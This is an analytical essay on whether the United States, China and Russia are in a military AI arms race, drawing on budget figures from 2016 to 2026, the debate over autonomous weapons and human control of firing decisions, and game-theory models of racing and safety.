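The best evidence for a race in 2016 was the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to regain a military lead over China and Russia. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014, and his deputy, Robert Work, filled in the details the following January, according to Herman's *The Pentagon's 'Smart' Revolution*. An "offset" uses a strength to make up for a weakness. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and in the 1970s it turned to guided weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 Russia and China had accurate missiles of their own. The Pentagon's flat budget could not buy more of everything, so Work looked to American technology companies for the next advantage.

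Work described five lines of work, which Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, lists:

1. autonomous systems that learn, for tasks such as cyber defence, where attacks come too fast for people;
2. human-machine collaboration, in which a computer sorts the information and a person decides;
3. assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for soldiers;
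4. combat teams of crewed and uncrewed machines;
5. semi-autonomous weapons that share data over a network.

Most of this has little to do with weapons that choose their own targets. Even the networked missiles were called semi-autonomous. Work and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, disagreed about how far to delegate the decision to fire.

The sums were also small. The Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the strategy in 2017, about 0.6 per cent of a $582.7 billion budget. It planned to spend $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion on teaming people with machines. The total averages $3.6 billion a year, so the plan contained no overall growth after the first year. Sadler, a US Navy captain who wanted more money for the strategy, still described "a race that has already begun".

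The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) was more urgent in tone. The board, a group of outside experts who advise the defence secretary, concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Pentagon must act immediately, both to exploit it and to counter its use by adversaries. It made three sets of recommendations:

- To speed up adoption, the Pentagon should find new ways to test autonomous systems, train people who understand them, protect them from hackers and prepare for enemy versions. The board considered this set far more important than any single weapons programme, because commanders will not use machines they have no reason to trust.
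- To show what autonomy was good for, it should run ten demonstrations. One would use underwater drones to clear sea mines, and another would use them to lay mines.
- To extend the technology, it should set researchers harder problems, such as swarms of cheap drones and software that plans air operations.

The board used "autonomy" broadly, for software that plans or advises as well as for vehicles. It found that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and uncrewed vehicles were still remotely operated, and that progress beyond this had been slow. Because of the tight budget, it chose not to recommend any major new programmes, which was a strange decision if the country was in an arms race. Much of the pressure it described came from business. American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014.

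The board discussed the weapons that worried campaigners, fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use, but made no specific recommendations on them, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* noted that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth.

### Selva's decade

In 2016 General Selva thought that a robot that could choose on its own whom to kill was about a decade away. That decade has now passed, and whether he was right depends on how good the robot's decisions have to be.

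Selva was probably too cautious if the robot only has to find a person who matches a description and shoot. The Cape Cod drone could already find and follow armed men in 2016, and adding a weapon was the easier part. Telling fighters from other armed people is harder. The Defense Science Board listed object recognition as available in 2016, but put "scene understanding" and "judgment, intuition" among the abilities that might come in the long term. No armed force has publicly demonstrated a weapon that can reliably make this distinction.

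The problem does not arise with the uncrewed fighters, the American machines closest to combat in 2026, because the Air Force has promised that a person will decide whether to fire. That promise is consistent with Selva's assurance that the United States did not intend to build the robot.

### What Russia and China had announced, and what they had

Russian officials made the boldest predictions. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, wrote in February 2013 that "walking, crawling, jumping, and flying robots" would fill future battlefields, and that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might be possible in the near future. Sadler quotes this as a sign of what the United States faced. But Gerasimov wrote it 21 months before Hagel announced the Third Offset, so it cannot have been a response to that strategy.

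Russia also had a target of making 30 per cent of its military equipment robotic by 2025, according to the US Congressional Research Service's later report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. "Robotic" is a much broader term than "autonomous". In 2016 Russia's arms exporter was advertising the Uran-9, a small robot tank whose crew steered it and fired its gun by remote control. The robots meant to guard missile sites were still in development.

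China's military said less in public. In March 2016, three days after Google's program AlphaGo finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on how AI would change the rules of war. Scharre cites it as an example of Chinese writing about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make decisions. The article shows what some officers were thinking about, but it doesn't show that China had a weapons programme. The government's main AI policy that year, a three-year plan issued in May, was civilian and aimed to create a market worth around 100 billion yuan.

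The Defense Science Board gave examples of how capable machines were spreading, including a cheap quadcopter and a Chinese underwater drone called the Haiyan, but neither was a weapon. The clearest autonomous weapon in Chinese service was the Israeli Harpy. Neither Beijing nor Moscow published a figure for military AI spending, so nobody outside those governments could say how fast it was growing.

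The two most famous pieces of evidence for an AI arms race both date from 2017. In July China's State Council issued a national plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. The plan was mostly about the economy, but it also called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". In a less often quoted part of the speech, he added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned.

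### The tests in 2016

China and the United States come closest to passing the test of rivalry. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China's military spending in 2016 was about a third of the American total. Each country planned for a possible war with the other. Russia spent about a ninth as much as the United States, but its nuclear arsenal made the two countries more evenly matched than their budgets were.

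Governments reacted to each other to some extent. When the Pentagon released the board's study in August 2016, Kendall wrote that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate", so the United States needed them to keep its edge, as Inside Defense reported. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, found that American plans had influenced the Chinese army's early thinking on AI. These reactions shaped ideas and plans more than purchases, and commercial progress would have pushed all three armed forces towards AI even if they had not been rivals.

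Military spending in 2016 does not meet the growth test for an arms race. SIPRI estimated that, after inflation, it rose that year by 1.7 per cent in the United States, 5.4 per cent in China and 5.9 per cent in Russia. Russia's spending then fell by about a fifth in 2017. These budgets are typical of countries modernising their forces at a normal pace or, in Russia's case, running short of money. A race confined to AI might still have been under way within them, but we can't tell from the published figures.

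### Scharre's objection to the phrase

By 2021 "AI arms race" had become a stock phrase. Scharre argued that it was wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and most of its benefits to a country will come from outside the armed forces. He also argued that military spending on AI was too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget.

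The first point holds up well, though it does not rule out a race in particular weapons that use AI. The second is weaker, because Wallace's test measures how fast spending grows, while Scharre's figure is a share of the total at one time. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also cost less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. The Third Offset's $3.6 billion in 2017 and Bloomberg's estimate of $5 billion in 2020 are not comparable, since the Third Offset paid for more than AI and the estimate covered only research. If they were comparable, the increase would have been nearly 12 per cent a year before inflation, close to Wallace's threshold. The figures therefore neither establish a race nor rule one out.

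Scharre still thought the competition could do harm. He described it as a security dilemma, in which a step that one state takes for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. One possible result was that armed forces would automate more and more just to keep up with their opponents' speed. He was willing to call this an "arms race" in the biologists' sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other.

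Scharre also worried that a government that believes it is in a race may send a system into service before engineers know how it fails. He thought this especially dangerous for machine learning, which can fail in ways that older software does not. His example of rushed testing was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

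The Osprey partly supports the argument by showing that an armed force under time pressure will skip important tests. But the pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the example also suggests that militaries can cut corners without a race. Scharre acknowledged that commanders want weapons that work and that they can control, which discourages them from cutting corners. But he thought competition would make them accept more risk than they otherwise would, and that governments should therefore stop telling each other they were in a race.

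The current US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, by contrast, wrote in an order to bring AI into a range of military systems that military AI "is going to be a race" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Lawfare quotes the order in an article that disputes whether the AI race is real. Whatever the level of spending, this is the attitude that Scharre warned about.

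Researchers still disagree about the label "arms race". The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, repeats the comparison with electricity and considers the military metaphor misleading. In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Schmid, Lambach and colleagues take a middle position, in which governments have a mix of security, economic and status motives and rarely use their chances to cooperate, according to a summary by PEASEC, their research group. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection by several scholars, describes overlapping contests in which AI intensifies older rivalries, for example in air combat, cyber warfare and nuclear deterrence, and rejects the idea of a single AI arms race. This last view fits the evidence best because it allows the answer to differ by weapon and by pair of countries.

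### The figures in 2026

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027, published in April 2026, looks much more like an arms race. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) puts the total at $1.45 trillion, up 44 per cent in one year. The largest increase was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported. This would probably be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

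That comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings all uncrewed programmes together under the group's oversight for the first time, so some of the money has only moved between headings. Over a quarter of the request is for shooting drones down. At the briefing recorded in the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, acting comptroller Jay Hurst said spending on drones and defences against them would triple. That is far less than a 240-fold increase, but still many times Wallace's threshold.

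Autonomy first got its own section in the budget the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The figures since 2016 cover different things, so they show the direction of spending more reliably than its rate of change.

| US budget year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of defence budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (request) | Third Offset Strategy | $3.6bn | 0.6% | Sadler |
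| 2020 (estimate) | AI research and development | $5bn | 0.7% | Scharre |
| 2026 (request) | Autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4bn | about 1.4% | DefenseScoop |
| 2027 (request) | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0bn | 3.7% | Department of War |
| 2027 (request) | AI and command networks | $58.5bn | 4.0% | Department of War |

Most of the 2027 money depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Through that bill, the Pentagon requested $39.2 billion of the sum for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and $46 billion of the sum for AI and command networks, as one-time funds to be spent over several years. Without the bill, the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems falls to $14.8 billion, about 10 per cent more than the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy a year earlier.

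The bill now looks unlikely to pass. In November 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for it and that the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The 2026 total was $1.009 trillion, so spending could stay almost flat instead of rising by 44 per cent.

The senators' plan lies in between. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a bill with an additional $3 billion for DAWG, a small fraction of the request but 13 times what the group received in 2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that one-time money gives companies no reason to build factories. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the previous special bill, the Pentagon had committed only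 half of the funds. The committee also puts its proposed defence budget at 3.22 per cent of the American economy, well below the Cold War average.

China's official defence budget has grown by between about 6.5 and 8 per cent every year since 2016, including 2026. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate, especially when prices in China are hardly rising, but below 10 per cent. China and the United States pass the test of rivalry and, more clearly than in 2016, the test of reaction, since deterring China is one of the four main aims in the Pentagon's budget book. Their total defence budgets do not pass the growth test. American spending on drones and AI probably passes it by itself, even if Congress grants only part of the request, but an arms race requires at least two countries, and Beijing still publishes no figure for military AI. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, expects growing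 military uses of AI and fear of depending on others to push more countries to develop their own.

Russia's spending has grown fastest. SIPRI estimated that it rose 38 per cent in 2024 alone, to about $149 billion, though Russia budgeted slightly less for 2026 than for 2025. The war in Ukraine caused the increase, not competition with the United States over AI. The war also helps to explain the American request. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on the Pentagon's drone programmes, the opening statement said that the war had "forever changed the character of modern warfare".

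For Russia and Ukraine, the tests for an arms race are easier to apply to drones than to budgets. Putin said in September 2024 that Russian forces had received about 140,000 drones the year before and that production would rise almost tenfold. Ukraine set a target of a million drones for 2024 and passed it. Each side was building in response to the other, and much faster than Wallace had in mind, so this is an arms race. But people steered most of those drones by remote control, so the race is mainly in cheap aircraft and only secondarily in AI.

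## Why might competition remove people from the decision to fire?

States can race to build drones and still have people steer them, as Russia and Ukraine mostly did. Competition removes people from the decision to fire only if weapons that attack without human approval have a military advantage and governments think the advantage is worth the accidents. In 2015 and 2016 officials expected such an advantage because machines react faster than people, enemies can jam radio links, and there are too few people to control large numbers of drones. They could only guess how often the weapons would fail.

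### The open letter of July 2015

The best-known warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The computer scientist Stuart Russell had the idea for it, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and a fellow researcher, Toby Walsh, announced it on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by then, as Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported. By January 2016 the number was 3,037, plus more than 17,000 other people, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, with 21 of the lab's staff. The researchers were well qualified to judge that such weapons were feasible "within years,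 not decades". But most of the letter's argument is about how governments behave:

1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
2. The weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
3. They will then reach the black market, and with it terrorists, dictators and warlords.

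The first step assumes that rivals will notice the new weapon, feel threatened, and decide that the best response is a weapon of the same kind. Heather Roff, who helped draft the letter, defended this assumption in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), arguing that states fear relative gains, meaning any improvement in a rival's position compared with their own. If the United States began to fight with intelligent swarms, its competitors would want them too. Altmann and Sauer (2016), in *Speed Kills*, asked who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s and turned out not to exist.

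The history of the Harpy suggests that "virtually inevitable" is too strong. Israel is not a major power in the letter's sense, but its drone already selected its own targets. In *Ground Robotics*, his 2016 slides, Scharre noted that China had reportedly built its own version, while the United States had cancelled two similar experimental weapons, LOCAAS and Tacit Rainbow.

The second step assumes that the expensive part of the weapon is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. As with ALPHA, the computer can be very cheap. Roff expected the first such weapons to need more computing power than a Raspberry Pi offers, but far less code than the F-35's 24 million lines. The assumption is plausible for a small drone that attacks at short range, but not for an uncrewed fighter, which still needs a jet engine, a radar and missiles.

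The third step requires someone to steal the weapons, resell them or build them at home. Altmann and Sauer counted ten countries with armed drones in 2015, up from two in 2001, and listed Hamas and Hezbollah as having them too. But Roff wrote that anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun. If so, terrorists do not need a race between major powers to get a crude autonomous weapon. Roff argued that a race would still improve the technology and make older versions easier to find.

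The letter doesn't explain why a state that fears falling behind would want autonomous weapons in particular, when it could buy more remote-controlled ones.

### Speed, jamming and too few operators

Speed was the reason officials gave most often. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, used the example of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, which works out where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but that a force under attack "at machine speeds" needs a machine to protect it. That exception can grow, because a side facing faster or more numerous missiles has to automate more of its defence. If one side's guns return fire automatically, an opposing crew that stops to confirm its target may be killed before it can shoot. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human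 Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review in such a contest can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

Jamming matters most for drones that fly far from their operators. Work had heard from Ukrainian commanders that Russian jamming made their drones drop out of the sky. A drone that loses its radio link but can still navigate could fly home, circle until the link returns, attack a target that a person approved earlier, or choose a new target by itself. Only the last would make it an autonomous weapon, and that option is attractive mainly against moving targets. An operator can approve a bridge before launch, but a mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time the drone arrives.

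In 2017 Work said he preferred the option in which a person gives the weapon a list of, say, five targets in order of priority before launch, according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017). If the weapon could not find them, it would dive into the sea or destroy itself. This option keeps the choice of target with a person, but it wastes weapons and misses launchers.

Operators are in short supply because a large group of drones can find possible targets faster than a few people can review them. If 50 drones each found one every five minutes, their operators would face ten decisions a minute. One operator would have six seconds for each, and giving every decision a full minute would take ten operators working without a break. In 2015 the Pentagon still needed several operators for each uncrewed system, but Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm. The commander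 could approve targets in groups, such as every tank in a certain valley. The larger and vaguer the group, the more the software decides. Moyes of Article 36 feared this when he warned that armies would broaden the meaning of "attack".

The need for speed often comes from a rival's autonomous weapons, but the other two pressures can exist without them. A rival that has a person make every decision to fire can still jam radio links, and a shortage of operators depends largely on budgets. If Russia and China had promised in 2016 to keep people in control, and had kept the promise, the United States would still have had these two reasons to automate.

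### Work, Kendall and the Army

On 30 March 2016, Work said publicly that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete. AFP's report *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) took this as a hint that American policy could change. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* quotes him as also saying at the event, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He allowed an exception for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes a remark from May in which Work asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are faster, "even if they're bad".

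Work answered that people working with machines would beat machines alone. By October he had told Rosenberg and Markoff that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop". But his list of five targets shows he did not mean that a person would approve each shot.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, thought Work might be right about human-machine teams for now, but did not know how long that would last. At an Army conference in August 2016, covered in Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he described an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed at the source and waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," Kendall said. He expected other countries to do it, with less concern for civilians, and thought this would put the United States at "a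 fundamental disadvantage".

Three Army leaders answered him the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second most senior civilian, said American soldiers protect people and would not compromise on that just because their enemies had different values. General Dennis Via said the rules of war still applied. General David Perkins argued that autonomy was not entirely new, since nobody can call back an artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path. He said the Army would still go through the same lengthy checks before an attack, even with far more autonomous weapons.

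Murphy and Via accepted that restraint might put the Army at a disadvantage, and thought it should show restraint anyway. That position is coherent, but it leaves open how a commander would win the fight. Perkins's comparison with artillery is weaker. Unlike a weapon such as the Harpy, a shell lands where the gunners choose and is in the air too briefly for much to change.

Kendall also overstated how strictly American policy limited him. He told the conference that the policy required "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners wanted but the Pentagon had not adopted. He was one of the senior officials who could approve an autonomous weapon under the 2012 directive. A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had not suggested changing the policy and had only warned that American care for civilians might become a disadvantage.

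Kendall, who went on to run the Air Force, has kept to this view. In 2026 he published *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It Or Not* (Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*). He told a panel that year to "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, although "you got to be confident of that" (Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*). That condition is stricter than the one in Work's 2016 question, in which the machines' decisions were faster but bad.

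### A game between two states

A simple game shows when rivalry leads two states to delegate firing decisions to machines, even though both would be better off if neither did. Each state chooses whether to delegate or keep people in control. If both keep control, each gets 3 points. If only one delegates, it gets 4 for its military advantage and the other gets 0. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out and each gets 2, because war is now faster and harder to stop. A state that delegates also loses k points, the expected harm from its own weapons' failures, such as shooting down friendly aircraft or starting a fight by mistake. The points are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

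| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 − k |
| **A delegates** | A gets 4 − k, B gets 0 | A gets 2 − k, B gets 2 − k |

State A can work out its best choice in each column. If B keeps control, A compares 3 with 4 − k, so it delegates only if k is below 1. If B delegates, A compares 0 with 2 − k, so it delegates if k is below 2. B's position is the same. There are therefore three cases:

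| Cost of failures | A's reward for delegating if B keeps control (3 for keeping it) | A's reward for delegating if B delegates (0 for keeping control) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, e.g. k = 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Both delegate, whatever they expect of each other |
| Medium, e.g. k = 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| High, e.g. k = 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Both keep control, whatever they expect of each other |

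When k is below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and end up with less than the 3 points they could have had. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test problems for AI models, presents talks on autonomous weapons as this kind of game, in which a side that accelerates alone gains "a decisive edge in the air". One of the models it tested chose to accelerate and another chose to limit the weapons.

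Between 1 and 2, the game becomes what Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls a stag hunt. Both states like mutual control best, so neither has a reason to depart from it. But mutual delegation is also stable, because a state that returned to human control while the other still delegated would get 0. In this pure form of the security dilemma, fear alone can make both states delegate, even though neither wants to exploit the other.

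The amount of trust a state needs in its rival depends on k. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps control. Keeping control then earns 3p on average, and delegating earns 2 − k + 2p, so keeping control is better if p is greater than 2 − k. If k is 1.5, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will keep control. If k is 1.1, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, and if k is 1.9, more than 10 per cent.

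Trust doesn't help when k is below 1, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains the most by breaking its own promise. To keep the promise, it has to expect some penalty for breaking it. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a state that delegates in secret, early enough for its rival to do the same. Cheating then earns 4 − k − 2q on average, which is less than 3 if q is above (1 − k)/2. With k at 0.5, a chance of detection above one in four is enough to deter cheating. This is encouraging, but the inspectors would have to find a difference in software, which is much harder than counting missiles. Jervis adds that states can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it repeatedly, since by cheating they would lose their rival's future cooperation.

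Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In this game, that is the fear of getting 0. If good air defences and spare forces raised the 0 to 1, keeping control would be the better choice at any k above 1, even against a rival that delegates, so the range in which fear decides the outcome would disappear. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI.

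A government's belief about k matters as much as the true figure. Suppose k is 1.5, but both governments think it is 0.5. Both delegate, expecting at least 1.5 points, and get 0.5 each. One overconfident government is enough to cause this. If A underestimates k and delegates, B may know the true figure and still delegate, because it gets 0.5 by delegating and 0 by keeping people in control. Horowitz argues that such overconfidence is most likely early in a technology's life, when people expect more of it than it can do. Later there may be "trust gaps", in which the technology is better than its users believe. In the game, a trust gap keeps people in control for longer than the failure rate alone would justify.

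The game also leaves out the harm that a state's failures do to other people. If a drone kills villagers in a third country, k includes only as much of that harm as the government cares about or has to pay for. The value of k also varies by weapon. For a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water, k was low enough that navies delegated the decision to fire decades ago, without waiting for rivals to do so. For a drone that hunts gunmen in a town, k is probably much higher, at least for a government that wants to avoid killing civilians.

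Work and Kendall asked what the United States should do if its rivals delegate, which covers only one column of the table. Jervis found the same omission in a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases in which Britain built one, Russia did, or both did, but not the case in which neither did, and it recommended building. If a government looks only at the column in which its rival delegates, it will delegate at any k below 2, and when k is between 1 and 2 it will miss the better outcome available to both.

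### Racing to the precipice

In the two-state game, k is fixed. In practice, governments can lower it by testing their weapons for longer, but then a rival may finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They had in mind teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, though they thought the model could extend to other arms races. It has four parts:

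- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s, is how careful the team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, so with an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

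For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.8 scores −0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6 scores −0.1. The weaker team wins because it is less careful, and there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level, s. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The equilibrium is s = µ/(en), where the gain and the loss balance, or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

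If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level by how far ahead it is. It has to be just careless enough that the second team would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. That safety level equals the lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

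For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity reduces the risk, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to between 80 and 83 per cent. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about themselves or each other, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. As the second row shows, knowing about each other as well as themselves is not always worse than knowing only about themselves.

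The model fits the testing of weapons better than the decision to fire them. An armed force that skips tests can put a weapon into service sooner, just as a team in the model finishes sooner by taking fewer precautions. But the model has a single winner and a single disaster that ruins everyone. A state that fields an autonomous drone a year after its rival still has a useful drone. Most failures would hurt the people nearby and leave the rival unharmed, and the army could then ground and repair the weapon. A war that machines started by accident would be closer to the model's disaster. The pressure to cut corners on most weapons is therefore probably weaker than the model predicts. During a war it may be stronger, because Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory.

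The result on information is consistent with the two-state game, in which it helps to know what the rival is doing, because the two involve different kinds of information. The information in the model is about capability, while the states in the game need to know whether the rival has kept people in control. Governments could therefore gain by being open about their testing and their rules for firing, but lose by revealing how close they are to catching up. Robert Work planned to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", showing rivals some capabilities and hiding others. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can also get in the way of trust.

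### Would commanders want such weapons?

An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do may refuse to use it. In 2017, Work relied on this reluctance when he described the Pentagon's slow testing as a safeguard that makes sure machines "do exactly what you expect them to". Horowitz also notes that armed forces are often conservative about new technology. In terms of the game, officers already take k into account, and they may give it a high value.

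This restrains armed forces, but less than it seems to. Scharre points out that a military can be slow overall and still rush the dangerous part. The F-35 took 25 years from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, which Kendall himself called "acquisition malpractice". Armed forces also accept accidents that other employers would not. Accidents caused nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

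Peacetime tests may not give officers the figure they need, either. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that software trained in one environment can be confidently wrong in another, and that enemies will look for ways to fool it. The true k therefore depends partly on an enemy who is trying to raise it. A predictable weapon can also fire by itself, as the Phalanx does. The wish for predictable weapons is a reason to avoid unreliable autonomous ones, but not a reason to keep a person in the loop once the software is reliable.

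Work's belief in human-machine teams came partly from chess. In 2005, eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. Work concluded that human strategy combined with a computer's calculation was better than either alone. The Air Force is applying the same idea in its new uncrewed fighters, which can take orders from a pilot flying nearby.

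The advantage did not last in chess. Programs have become so strong that a human partner now rarely improves on their moves, which supports Kendall's doubt about how long Work would be right. War is less orderly than chess, and people may remain better than machines for many years at noticing that a situation is strange or that an attack would be a political mistake. But a team needs time to confer and a working radio link. Without them, a machine alone is competing with a team that can't communicate. Work's argument is therefore much stronger for planning an air campaign than for stopping a missile.

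### Misjudging the rival

American officials feared that rivals would delegate freely to machines, but they had little evidence that any would. Work called it a "hypothesis" that authoritarian governments, which see people as the weak link, would "naturally gravitate" towards full automation. He based it on Soviet plans for an automated strike system and on General Gerasimov's prediction of robotic units. An autocrat could just as easily decide to keep people in control, since a ruler who does not trust officers to act alone may not trust a machine to do so. People still controlled Russia's robot tank remotely in 2016. Horowitz notes that China has since joined the United States, Britain and France in stating that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The promise covers only nuclear weapons and is hard to check, but it does not suggest that China is eager to hand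 over control.

Rivals could misread the United States too. In April 2016 Altmann and Sauer, two researchers in Germany, wrote that Work had recently said the delegation of lethal authority would "inexorably happen". Nine days earlier, he had promised in Washington that it would not. If two specialists in a friendly country got that impression, planners in Moscow and Beijing may have too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that companies selling military AI may exaggerate the threats their products are supposed to counter.

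The game can be used to estimate roughly how much a state loses from each mistake. When k is 1.5, a state that trusts a rival who then delegates gets 0, when it could have had 0.5 by delegating as well. A state that wrongly distrusts its rival gets 2.5 instead of 3 at first, but both get 0.5 once the rival responds. In this case suspicion does more harm than misplaced trust. The opposite is true if being exploited means losing a war, as Kendall believed, and a government that expects this will trust its rivals very little.

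In this game, a state is better off if its rival keeps people in control, whatever the state does itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly concludes, by different reasoning, that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control, because fully autonomous weapons would be more dangerous than those adversaries' officers. A state that finds a serious flaw in a common type of targeting software therefore has a reason to warn its rival, even though the warning reveals some of what it knows. A rival that learns how often such weapons fail will raise its estimate of k and may decide to keep its officers in charge.

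## Can people supervise weapons that act faster than they do?

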